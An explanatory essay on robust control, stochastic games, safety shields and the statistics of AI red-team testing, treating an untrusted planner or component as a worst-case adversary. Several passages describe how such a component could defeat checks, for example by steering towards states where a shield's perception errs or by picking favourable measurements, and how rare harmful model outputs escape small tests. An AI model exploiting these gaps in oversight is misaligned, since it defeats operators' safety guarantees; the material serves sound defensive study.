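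The H-infinity controller removes the old deviation completely, so the new one is w + v. The adversary's best push copies the noise, which doubles every deviation and gives the last figure in the H-infinity row, an average cost of 2 × 2² = 8. If the adversary had to push before seeing the noise, the variances would add and the average cost would be 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, so half of the cost comes from letting the adversary see the noise first.

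Engineers also use mixed H2/H-infinity control, where H2 refers to the average cost. They set a limit on the worst case and then look for the controller with the lowest average cost within that limit, as *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (2024) explains. For the boiler, lowering the limit from 3.62 to 3 raises the average cost by 1.4%. A limit of 2.5 raises it by 6.6%, and a limit of 2 raises it by 24%.

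*Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an example with three state variables. One design reduced the worst-case cost by 53% and raised the average cost by only 3%. Another reduced the worst-case cost by 90% but nearly doubled the average cost. The first steps away from a design optimized only for average cost can thus raise that cost very little.

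The exact mixed problem is hard to solve, so the usual method minimises an upper bound on the average cost. Pai and colleagues proved that this bound has no false optima in which a search could get stuck. Minimising it can still give a more cautious controller than necessary. For the boiler with a limit of 3, the result is a gain of 0.82, which raises the average cost 7% above LQG's instead of 1.4%.

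### An adversary who changes the probabilities

A limit on energy suits pushes and vibrations better than events such as a failed backup. For events, an analyst can let the adversary change the probabilities and charge it for the change. The usual measure of the change from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(i) log(Q(i)/P(i)).

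It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. If the adversary pays k for each unit, the best it can achieve is

max over Q of E_Q[cost] − k KL(Q, P) = k log E_P[exp(cost/k)].

The right-hand side contains no adversary, only an average under the original distribution P. To prove the formula, let Z = E_P[exp(cost/k)] and define a tilted distribution

Q*(i) = P(i) exp(cost(i)/k) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives cost(i) = k log Z + k log(Q*(i)/P(i)). Substituting this into the adversary's objective turns it into

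k log Z − k KL(Q, Q*).

The last term subtracts a quantity that is never negative, so the adversary does best by making that quantity zero, which means choosing Q = Q*. The result is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *InFlow* (2026) uses to plan seasonal energy storage.

Suppose harm has a loss of 1 and a probability of 1%, and k is 0.2. The tilt multiplies the weight on harm by exp(5), or about 148.4, so Z = 0.99 + 0.01 × 148.4 = 2.474. The formula gives 0.2 × log 2.474, or about 0.18. The adversary raises the probability of harm to 1.484/2.474, or about 60%, and incurs a penalty of about 0.42.

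| Price k | Probability the adversary chooses | Value of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.54 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 1 |

A very high price gives the ordinary average, and a price close to zero gives the worst case.

Engineers had a separate reason to study the right-hand side of the formula, because controllers minimise it in risk-sensitive control. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) explains that an ordinary average often underestimates rare, extreme outcomes, while the exponential gives them extra weight. For large k, the right-hand side is close to the average cost plus 1/(2k) times the variance of the cost.

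The formula also links risk-sensitive control to H-infinity control. Shifting the mean of normal noise with variance 1 by v gives a relative entropy of v²/2, so the adversary's penalty is kv²/2. This is the energy penalty from the H-infinity game with γ² = k/2. For the boiler, risk-sensitive control with k = 7.5 gives the mixed controller in the earlier table. When k is 4 or less, the risk-sensitive objective is infinite for every controller, because γ² is at or below the limit of 2. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) identifies risk-sensitive linear control as a special case of mixed H2/H-infinity design.

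### Choosing the price

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) brought these ideas together for economists who doubt their own models. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* shows that three approaches can lead to the same decisions: making the decision-maker more risk-averse, shifting probabilities toward bad outcomes, and adding a malevolent second player. An analyst can therefore calculate with the easiest approach and explain the result with another.

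None of the three approaches determines k, even though lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 in the table raises the value of the same harm from 0.031 to 0.54. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) suggest choosing k using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would confuse the original model with the adversary's. The decision-maker then prepares only for models that the data could plausibly have failed to rule out.

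Suppose the log for the plant's backup covers 100 independent hours. The best test for distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 3% would be wrong about 23% of the time, so it is reasonable to worry about a rate of 3%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.89. A k of 0.2 corresponds to a rate of 60%. Ten hours of records would be enough to distinguish that rate from 1% with an error rate of about 0.3%, so a k of 0.2 is much too pessimistic by this standard.

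The standard makes sense for mistakes in a model but not for a saboteur, because someone who leaves the backup alone until the hour of the attack has no effect on the earlier records, however long they are. Using relative entropy also means that the adversary can never choose an event to which the original model gives probability zero, so if the analyst has left a type of failure out of the model, no choice of k will add it.

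The adversary has raised the probability of harm to 60%, so the value of 0.18 is not a bound on that probability either. To get a bound, the analyst needs a limit L on the relative entropy. The probability of harm is then at most the formula's value plus kL, for any k. With L = 0.0132 and k = 0.89, the bound is 3%. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) connects the two versions for long-running processes. The analyst still has to justify L, as with any uncertainty set in a robust MDP.

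Setting k very low to be safe has a drawback. Hansen and Sargent warn in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that focusing only on bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

### Barrier functions and the water tank

A safety claim needs the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state, which an average cost doesn't provide. Barrier functions can bound this probability without calculating every possible path. A barrier function B assigns each state a nonnegative danger score, which is at most δ in the starting states and at least Δ in the unsafe ones.

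For a system with both random and worst-case influences, Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan require that, in every safe state,

E[max of B(next state)] ≤ B(current state).

The maximum covers the adversary's choices, and the average is over the random draw. This is a supermartingale condition, which means that the score doesn't rise on average even when the adversary does its worst. Now follow the system until it first becomes unsafe. Its average score at that point is at most δ. The runs that became unsafe contribute at least Δ each and the others contribute at least zero, so

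P(ever unsafe) ≤ δ/Δ.

Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan describe the water tank but don't calculate a bound for it, so suppose it starts with 10 units of water. Monthly rain adds 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and consumers take between 3 and 5. The danger is that the tank runs dry, and its capacity is large enough to ignore. The worst demand is always 5. A suitable score is B(x) = exp(−cx), which is at least 1 when the tank is empty. In the worst case, one month multiplies the average score by

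exp(−c(6 − 5) + c² × 2²/2).

This factor is at most 1 if c is at most 0.5. With c = 0.5, the score starts at exp(−5), so the probability that the tank ever runs dry is at most 0.7%, whatever the consumers do within their limits.

If the analyst instead assumed that consumers always take the midpoint of 4 units, the bound would be 0.005%, about 150 times lower. If the analyst assumed the worst case for rainfall as well as demand, there would be no useful bound. The mixed bound depends heavily on the upper limit on demand. If consumers could take 6 units a month, the same as the average rainfall, the tank would be certain to run dry eventually.

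A barrier bound can be much higher than the true risk. The worst-case probability that the tank runs dry within six months is only about 0.1%. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan give another example, in which a level rises by at most 0.2 per step and is dangerous above 20, so it can't become dangerous within four steps if it starts at 19.2 or below. Yet to keep the risk below 25%, their first method accepts only starting levels up to 1, and their improved method accepts only those up to 4.6.

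The improved method replaces each random draw with its average. This is valid if the score is concave (curving downwards or straight) and the set of possible next states is convex in the current state and the draw together. The bound then holds even against an adversary that knows all future draws.

One of their examples breaks the second condition. In each step, a random number v between −0.2 and 0.2 is drawn, and the adversary chooses γ between 0 and 1 and adds 2γv to the score. Replacing v with its average of zero suggests that the score doesn't rise, and for a starting score of 0.3 and a danger level of 1.2, they report a 25% bound on the probability of reaching the danger level. But an adversary that sees v can choose γ = 1 when v is positive and γ = 0 when it is negative. The score then rises by 0.1 per step on average and almost certainly reaches the danger level within 30 steps. Only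 12 of their 200 simulated runs did so, so the simulation can't have used this strategy. Using the average would be correct if the adversary had to choose γ before v was drawn.

Most barrier methods also assume that the analyst knows how the system works and how the noise behaves. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude that samples alone generally cannot establish guarantees over many steps. Their method certifies, with a chosen level of confidence, that from most safe states the system will probably still be safe one step later. That may be enough if the system visits its states more or less at random, but a hostile component could steer the system towards the states that the certificate leaves out.

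### Controllers that learn from the disturbances

An online controller makes no assumption about the pattern of the disturbances and adapts as they arrive. Lee and colleagues list this approach, known as regret minimisation, among the attempts to make robust control less conservative. The boiler's controller can work out the last disturbance from the change in temperature, and use it in the rule

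u(t) = −x(t) − h w(t−1),

where h is how strongly it expects the last push to continue. With h = 0, this is the H-infinity controller. If the boiler receives a constant push of 1, the best choice is h = 1, which costs 1 per step instead of 2. If the push alternates between 1 and −1, the best choice is h = −0.6, which costs only 0.2. But a controller that kept h = 1 against the alternating push would pay 13 per step, so it has to adjust h gradually.

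The regret is the controller's total cost minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, given the same disturbances. For bounded disturbances and suitable costs, some algorithms keep the regret roughly proportional to √T over T steps without any assumption about probabilities, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

This guarantee doesn't rule out a disaster. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000. Suppose the boiler bursts if the deviation reaches 20, which adds 400 to the cost under the ordinary formula. A burst can then fit within a regret of 1,000 and barely change the average cost per step. Assigning a much higher cost to a burst still wouldn't guarantee safety, because the best fixed rule might also burst the boiler, and the regret could then be zero.

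The regret comparison also holds the disturbances fixed. A hostile planner would have acted differently against a different controller, so low regret on the disturbances that occurred doesn't show that the operator chose a good controller against that planner. To make a safety claim, the operator would still need to bound the deviation separately, for example with a barrier function that covers every disturbance the planner can cause.

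## Verifying systems as stochastic games

Barrier functions can give bounds far above the true risk. If a system has a finite number of states, a computer can instead calculate the worst-case probability to any chosen precision. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives an example of what this method can prove: a drone reaches its target safely with probability at least 95%, whatever other aircraft do.

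A program called a model checker proves such claims from a model that the analyst writes. For the drone, the model lists the possible positions of the drone and the other aircraft, the actions available to each, and the probabilities of what happens next, which depend on the wind. The model is a stochastic game, in which players make choices and chance settles the rest. The model checker calculates

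max over the drone's strategies, min over the other aircraft's strategies, of P(safe arrival).

This number is the value of the game. If it is at least 0.95, the claim is true of the model, and the model checker can also output a strategy for the drone that achieves it. The minimum covers anything the other pilots might do, hostile or not.

### From one player to two

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one of two players, who picks the action there. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as the special case in which one player owns every state. The split is an MDP in which the component makes every choice. The model checker looks for the highest probability of harm that any strategy can reach.

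In an MDP, the planner sees the state before it acts, so the order of events in the model determines what information it can use. If the state includes whether the backup is down, the model checker returns 63.4% for a 100-hour run. To get the 1% for a planner that can't see the backup, the analyst has to leave the backup out of the state and sample its condition only after the planner has moved. This works because the planner moves only once. If it could try repeatedly during a long outage, each attempt would give it information about the backup, and the analyst would need a model with hidden states, which is much harder to solve.

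The MDP becomes a game when a defender, such as an operator who decides each hour which valve to guard, also makes choices. The claim is then that the defender has a strategy that keeps P(harm) ≤ e against every strategy of the component. An analyst who only wants to check one proposed defence can write that defence into the transition probabilities, which turns the game back into an MDP.

Turn-based games fit cases where one side sees the other's move before replying. In a concurrent game, both players choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice.

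### Value iteration

The usual way to solve these games is value iteration. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) reports that it outperforms the alternatives in practice and that more tools implement it than any other method. The model checker gives the target a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0, then repeatedly updates all the states. Each of the drone's states takes the value of its best action, each of the other aircraft's states takes the value of the action that is worst for the drone, and each chance event takes the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

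Suppose the drone can fly straight through a crossing or take a detour. On the detour, it arrives with probability 80%, the wind blows it back to the start with probability 18%, and it crashes with probability 2%. If it flies straight, another aircraft chooses whether to keep clear or cut across. The drone is certain to arrive if the aircraft keeps clear, and arrives with probability 90% if the aircraft cuts across.

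| Round | Crossing (other aircraft chooses) | Start, flying straight | Start, taking the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Limit | 90% | 90% | 97.6% |

After k rounds, the higher of the two figures for the start is the probability with which the drone can guarantee arriving within k moves. Later rounds can't lower this probability, so the 95% claim is already proved by round 3. An analyst who assumed that the other aircraft cuts across one time in ten would calculate a 99% chance of arriving by flying straight and choose that move, but the 95% claim would then be false in the worst case.

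Stopping early underestimates the value, which is cautious if the value is a probability of arriving but understates the risk if it is a probability of harm. A common rule is to stop once every change in value is below a small threshold. Suppose the backup is down in one hour out of 10,000, and the planner can see when it is down and has unlimited time. Harm is then eventually certain, but the first round gives a probability of only 0.0001 and every later round adds less than that. With a threshold of 0.001, the calculation would stop almost immediately and give a negligible risk.

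Grobelna and colleagues point out that the usual stopping rule gives no guarantee of precision. For concurrent games, they use bounded value iteration, which also maintains an upper estimate and stops when the two estimates are close. An upper estimate that starts at 1 can stay at 1 if the component can wait for ever without penalty, because waiting copies the old estimate into the new round. The method therefore has to find such loops and correct for them.

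### Choosing at the same moment

In a turn-based game, each player has a best strategy that involves no randomness, but in a concurrent game, a player may need to randomize to play well. Suppose a defender can guard one of two valves, A or B, while the component attacks one of them. The table gives the probability of harm.

| | Component attacks A | Component attacks B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender guards A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
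| Defender guards B | 1 | 0.05 |

The defender's best fixed choice is to always guard A. The attacker then targets B, and harm has probability 0.5. Always guarding B is worse, because an attack on A is then certain to succeed.

Now let the defender guard A with probability p. Harm then has probability

0.1p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p if the component attacks A, and

0.5p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.45p if it attacks B.

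Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.95/1.35, or about 0.70. The probability of harm is then 0.37 whichever valve the component attacks. The component can guarantee the same probability by attacking A one time in three, so the value of the game is 0.37.

The value depends on what each player can see. If the component sees which valve the defender has chosen, the game is turn-based and the coin toss is useless. The component always attacks the unguarded valve, so the defender does best by always guarding A, and the value returns to 0.5. If the defender instead sees the component's choice first, the value falls to 0.1. An analyst who doesn't know what the component can see should use 0.5.

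Value iteration also works for concurrent games, but the model checker has to solve a small table like this one for every state in every round. Suppose the component attacks one valve each hour. If the attack on a guarded valve fails, the operator catches the component and shuts it down. If the component attacks B while the defender is guarding A and the attack does no harm, nobody notices and the component can try again. The only entry in the table that changes is the 0.5, which becomes 0.5 + 0.5V, where V is the value of the game with one hour fewer left.

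| Hours left | Probability of guarding A | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.442 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.456 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.459 |

With more time left, the defender guards B more often, because an unnoticed attack on B gives the component another chance.

### How hard the games are to solve

Linear programming solves an MDP, and so the split, in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games, and Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, call this a major long-standing open problem. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) notes that the decision problem for these games is in NP ∩ coNP. This means that whether the answer to "is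 the value at least 0.95?" is yes or no, it has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, though finding the proof may take a long time.

In late 2026, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found a quasipolynomial algorithm for a class of turn-based games that includes the drone's. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power (log L)² for an input of length L. For an input of length 1,000, the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary exponential algorithm.

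Lu and colleagues prove that turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time if the number of random positions is fixed. Their method removes one random position at a time by replacing it with a fixed payoff x, solving the smaller game, and finding the x that equals the average of what follows. For the drone's detour, the condition is x = 0.8 + 0.18 × max(0.9, x), which gives 97.6% without iteration. But the exponent in the running time can double with each random position, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. I doubt that anyone will use the method on a real plant.

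Concurrent games are harder, partly because their values can be irrational. With no limit on the hours, the value of the valve game is exactly √1.7125 − 0.85, although every number in the table is a short decimal. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that deciding whether a concurrent game's value reaches an exact threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a number is positive given only a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications that produces it. Such a number can be too long to write out, since squaring 2 fifty times in a row gives a number with hundreds of trillions of digits.

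A safety claim can usually tolerate a small margin, which makes the problem easier. Asadi and Chatterjee show that deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP. Chatterjee and two other researchers had announced a result of this kind in 2004 for the probability of reaching a target, but their proof was wrong. One obstacle is that even a nearly optimal strategy may need probabilities so small that the number of digits grows exponentially with the size of the game, so a proof can't simply consist of the strategy written out.

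### Games with uncertain probabilities

Suppose the guard on valve A may fail with probability up to 0.2 instead of 0.1. The defender should then guard A with probability 0.76, and the value rises from 0.37 to 0.39. If B's guard may also fail with probability up to 0.1 instead of 0.05, the value is 0.40. A defender who kept guarding A with probability 0.70 would face a harm probability of 0.44 in either case.

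He and Parker extend this calculation to any concurrent game in which the analyst knows only an interval for each probability. They add nature as an extra player, who picks the probabilities within the intervals after the others have acted. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the defender. These are also the best for the component, so the analyst can merge nature and the component into one player, as with the untrusted planner in a robust MDP, and get an ordinary two-player concurrent game.

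The model checker doesn't have to build the larger game. In each round, for each state, it

1. takes each pair of actions and finds the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for the defender, by moving as much probability as possible to the worst next states;
2. uses these probabilities to fill in a table like the one for the valves;
3. solves the table by linear programming, which gives the state's new value.

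For probability intervals that are independent across states and actions (the rectangular case), He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature picks before or after the players. They also require every event with a non-zero upper limit to have a lower limit above zero, so an analyst who isn't sure that some failure is possible has to give it a tiny minimum probability or leave it out.

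The method changes when the players' goals are not directly opposed, as with two robots that each want to reach their own destination. Nature can then no longer be placed on one player's side against the other, so He and Parker have it minimise the sum of the players' payoffs. They look for a robust Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by deviating, whatever the probabilities within the intervals. Such an equilibrium may not exist. If a robot can take either of two routes, each with a success probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the better route depends on the true probabilities, so no choice is best for all of them. Because nature minimises the sum, an apparent equilibrium may also fail under other permitted probabilities that favour one player. The algorithm therefore checks each candidate by calculating the most that either player could gain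 by deviating.

An equilibrium predicts how players will behave if they pursue the goals in the model. It doesn't bound the harm from a component with other goals, so a claim about an untrusted component must rest on the zero-sum version of the game.

He and Parker added both versions to PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker, and ran them on an Apple M1 processor. Zero-sum games with intervals took at most about twice as long as the same games with exact probabilities, including some with over two million states. One large example was faster with intervals (4,261 seconds instead of 4,670) because the values settled in fewer rounds. Intervals slowed the other version much more. For two robots on a grid, with 20,450 states, the time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes.

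The same example shows how small uncertainties accumulate. Allowing each probability to vary by 0.01 lowered the sum of the two robots' success probabilities from 0.49 to 0.40.

### Shields

Solving a game can also produce a safeguard called a shield, which checks each action that an untrusted controller proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof covers the shield and does not depend on what the controller proposes.

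The simplest shields come from games without chance. Hsain and Almuhammadi compute theirs by working backwards from the unsafe states. They add to the unsafe set any state where the attacker can move into it, and any state where all of the defender's available moves lead into it. When no more states can be added, the defender has a safe move in every remaining state, and the shield allows only those moves. The result guarantees only safety. In their simulations of two computer networks, both certified as defensible, the defenders kept an average of 22.7% of the machines clean in one and 80.7% in the other.

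Chance makes it harder to judge actions one at a time. If a run may carry at most a 1% risk in total and two successive actions each carry 1%, either action is acceptable alone but not both. Baier and colleagues note that how much one decision contributes to the overall probability depends on later choices. A shield can handle this by giving each state a risk score, as a barrier function does, and allowing only actions that don't raise the score on average. Baier and colleagues extend certificates for MDPs to stochastic games and use them to describe many safe strategies at once, so the controller keeps some freedom.

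A cruder rule is to allow any action whose risk is at most λ, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of harm over n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 1%, the bound for 100 steps is 63.4%, and lowering it to 1% requires a λ of about 0.01%. Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available in the same state, which gives no overall bound because even the safest action may be very dangerous. An absolute limit avoids this problem, but the controller can get stuck in a state where the shield allows no action.

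### What the environment has to satisfy

A shield protects a real system only if that system behaves like the model. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, state precisely what this requires. One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a certain point. At the start of each control cycle, the shield lets the controller accelerate only if the train could accelerate for the whole cycle and still brake in time. The distance it needs is

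vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B),

where v is the speed, T the length of the cycle, A the acceleration and B the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a one-second cycle and A and B both 1 metre per second squared, this is 241 metres. If less track than that remains, the shield makes the train brake.

Suppose a downhill slope reduces the real braking rate to 0.9 metres per second squared. A train that accelerates with exactly 241 metres left will be moving at 21 metres per second one second later, with 220.5 metres to go. It needs 245 metres to stop, so it overruns by 24.5 metres, although the proof contains no mistake.

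Feng and colleagues reduce this risk by treating such quantities as unknown. The shield starts with cautious limits on them and relaxes the limits as measurements come in. Because measurements are noisy, each new limit has a small probability of being wrong. The shield subtracts that probability from a safety budget that starts at ε, such as one in a million, and stops changing the limits when the budget runs out. Whatever the controller does and however long the train runs, it stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

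This holds in what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, which has to meet two conditions:

- Whenever the shield's assumptions hold and it allows an action, anything that can happen next in the environment must also be possible in the model.
- The measurements must follow the formula and the noise distribution in the model.

The condition on events restricts what can happen but not how often, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the worst permitted track slope at every moment. All of ε comes from the measurements, so the assumptions about random draws now apply to the sensor noise. The noise must be independent and have a known distribution, and nobody may tamper with the sensors.

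The controller must not be able to choose measurements by their results either. If each estimate has a 1% chance of being wrong, a controller that could take 100 estimates and keep the most favourable would end up with a wrong one 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore let the controller decide how to weigh the measurements only before it sees them, and the shield uses each measurement once.

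### When the shield cannot see clearly

The train's shield is given the train's exact position and speed. Scarbro and colleagues instead study an aircraft that taxis along a centreline and has to estimate its position from camera images. A neural network that outputs a single position will sometimes be wrong, so they have it output a set of positions. They use test images to choose the size of the set so that it contains the true position with, for example, 95% probability. The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable at every position in the set.

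Much of the guarantee is lost when perception is imperfect. The bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ applies only when perception is perfect and the aircraft never gets stuck. For imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues leave even a guarantee about the next action to future work. Their 95% holds for images from the same distribution as the test images, which come from an unshielded aircraft steering at random. A shielded aircraft visits different places, and a hostile controller could steer towards those where the network makes the most mistakes. The component would then influence the random draws, contrary to the second premise.

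Even if the 95% figure were correct at each step and the errors were independent, all the sets in a run of 30 steps would contain the true position with a probability of only 21%. Raising the figure to 99.5% per step increases this probability to 86%, but it also makes the sets larger, so fewer actions are acceptable in every position in a set. In the simulations, a higher figure made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck.

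### The model may be wrong

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that their proofs apply only to the model. Intervals help if the analyst has the right list of events and is unsure only of their probabilities, and adaptive shields help if the unknown quantities have the form that the model assumes. Neither helps if the analyst left something out of the model. If the component in the valve game has a third option, such as cutting the power to both guards, that does harm with probability 0.9, the value is at least 0.9 however precisely the analyst knows the rest of the table.

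Defenders of verification reply that tests and simulations also depend on assumptions, and that a proof at least requires the analyst to write them down. An engineer can then check each one separately, for example by measuring the train's braking rate on the steepest slope. I think this defence is fair for trains and valves, where physics limits what can happen, but weaker for a component whose possible actions nobody can list. The best remedy then is to restrict the component to a known set of actions, as Baheri and Wei's filter for software tools does.

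### The model may be too large

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Twenty valves that can each be open or shut have about a million combined states, and 40 have about a trillion. A drone and three other aircraft on a grid of 10,000 squares have 10¹⁶ states. The shield for the taxiing aircraft has the same problem, because the 15 positions in its model form 32,767 possible sets.

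Treating the planner as worst-case makes the model smaller, because the model needs to include only the planner's available actions. Modeling its reasoning would take a vast number of states. The model can also leave out the planner's memory when the question is whether the system ever reaches a harmful state. A planner that sees the current state can maximize the probability of harm, or come arbitrarily close to the maximum, without remembering anything earlier.

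Scarbro and colleagues suggest computing the shield during operation, only for the sets of positions that occur. Feng and colleagues' proofs avoid listing states by using formulas that cover every position and speed of the train at once, but some of them need an expert's help. He and Parker found that the running time seemed to depend more on the number of actions than on the number of states, so a large model with few choices may still be manageable.

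An analyst can also merge similar states, which usually loosens the bound. In the earlier example with hot hours, the backup was down 5.5% of the time in a hot hour and 0.5% otherwise. Merging the two kinds of hour leaves one state whose failure rate can be anywhere between those figures. The model checker then has to use 5.5% for every hour, and the bound for a planner that sees the backup rises from 63.4% to 99.7%.

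## Test results and safety cases for AI models

A model checker needs a list of everything that can happen, and nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model, so developers rely mostly on tests. They give the model a set of prompts or tasks, count the harmful responses and infer how often it will cause harm once people use it. This inference usually treats the model's behavior as random rather than worst-case. It also depends on the assumptions that the model can't tell a test from real use, that the trials are independent, that each kind of input is as common in the test as in deployment, and that no attacker chooses the inputs.

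### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails in each trial with the same probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1% and n is 299, this is just under 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For larger tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n.

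| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails in either 0.1% or 0.05% of trials. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. The same benchmark is much more informative about common failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14.

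Kaur's minimum standard is that a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should at least halve the odds of a given failure rate relative to a rate half as high. She takes 100,000 trials as the practical limit for a test. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean trials don't meet the standard. If the alternative were a model that never fails, the threshold would be about 0.7 in 100,000.

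A developer needs more evidence when the stakes are higher. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the higher and lower rates are equally likely before the test. The developer then needs a result that cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. By Kaur's calculation, that takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

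These figures assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many versions of one request. If each request appears in 25 versions whose results have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Published reports seldom give enough detail to make this correction. Kaur examined nine public disclosures by leading developers and found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials.

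A skilled attempt to break the model can provide far more evidence than a single random prompt. Suppose a team of testers can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe become nine times lower. If unsafe models fail on 0.1% of random prompts and safe models on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the team can also break 90% of safe models, its failure to break this one is no evidence of whether the model is safe. To learn its success rate against unsafe models, the team has to practise on a model it knows is unsafe. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it tries, because each prompt is adapted to the last response.

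### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

People send popular models billions of prompts, so a failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to forecast such failures from a small test. For each prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will respond harmfully to that prompt. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will almost always look safe in a test that samples one response.

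They then measure how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let p be the level that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, and define a score ψ = −log(−log p). The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large n,

log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

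Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. The logarithm of this elicitation probability halves as the prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 3% chance of eliciting a failure, and one in 100,000 has at least an 18% chance. A test that sampled one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no failures.

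Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models, with up to 100,000 generated prompts that sought information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question, with an average error of five percentage points.

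Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword because this takes little compute, although a real harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that users do not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to a thousand times the number of test prompts. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has the data to check that directly.

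### Estimating small probabilities

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

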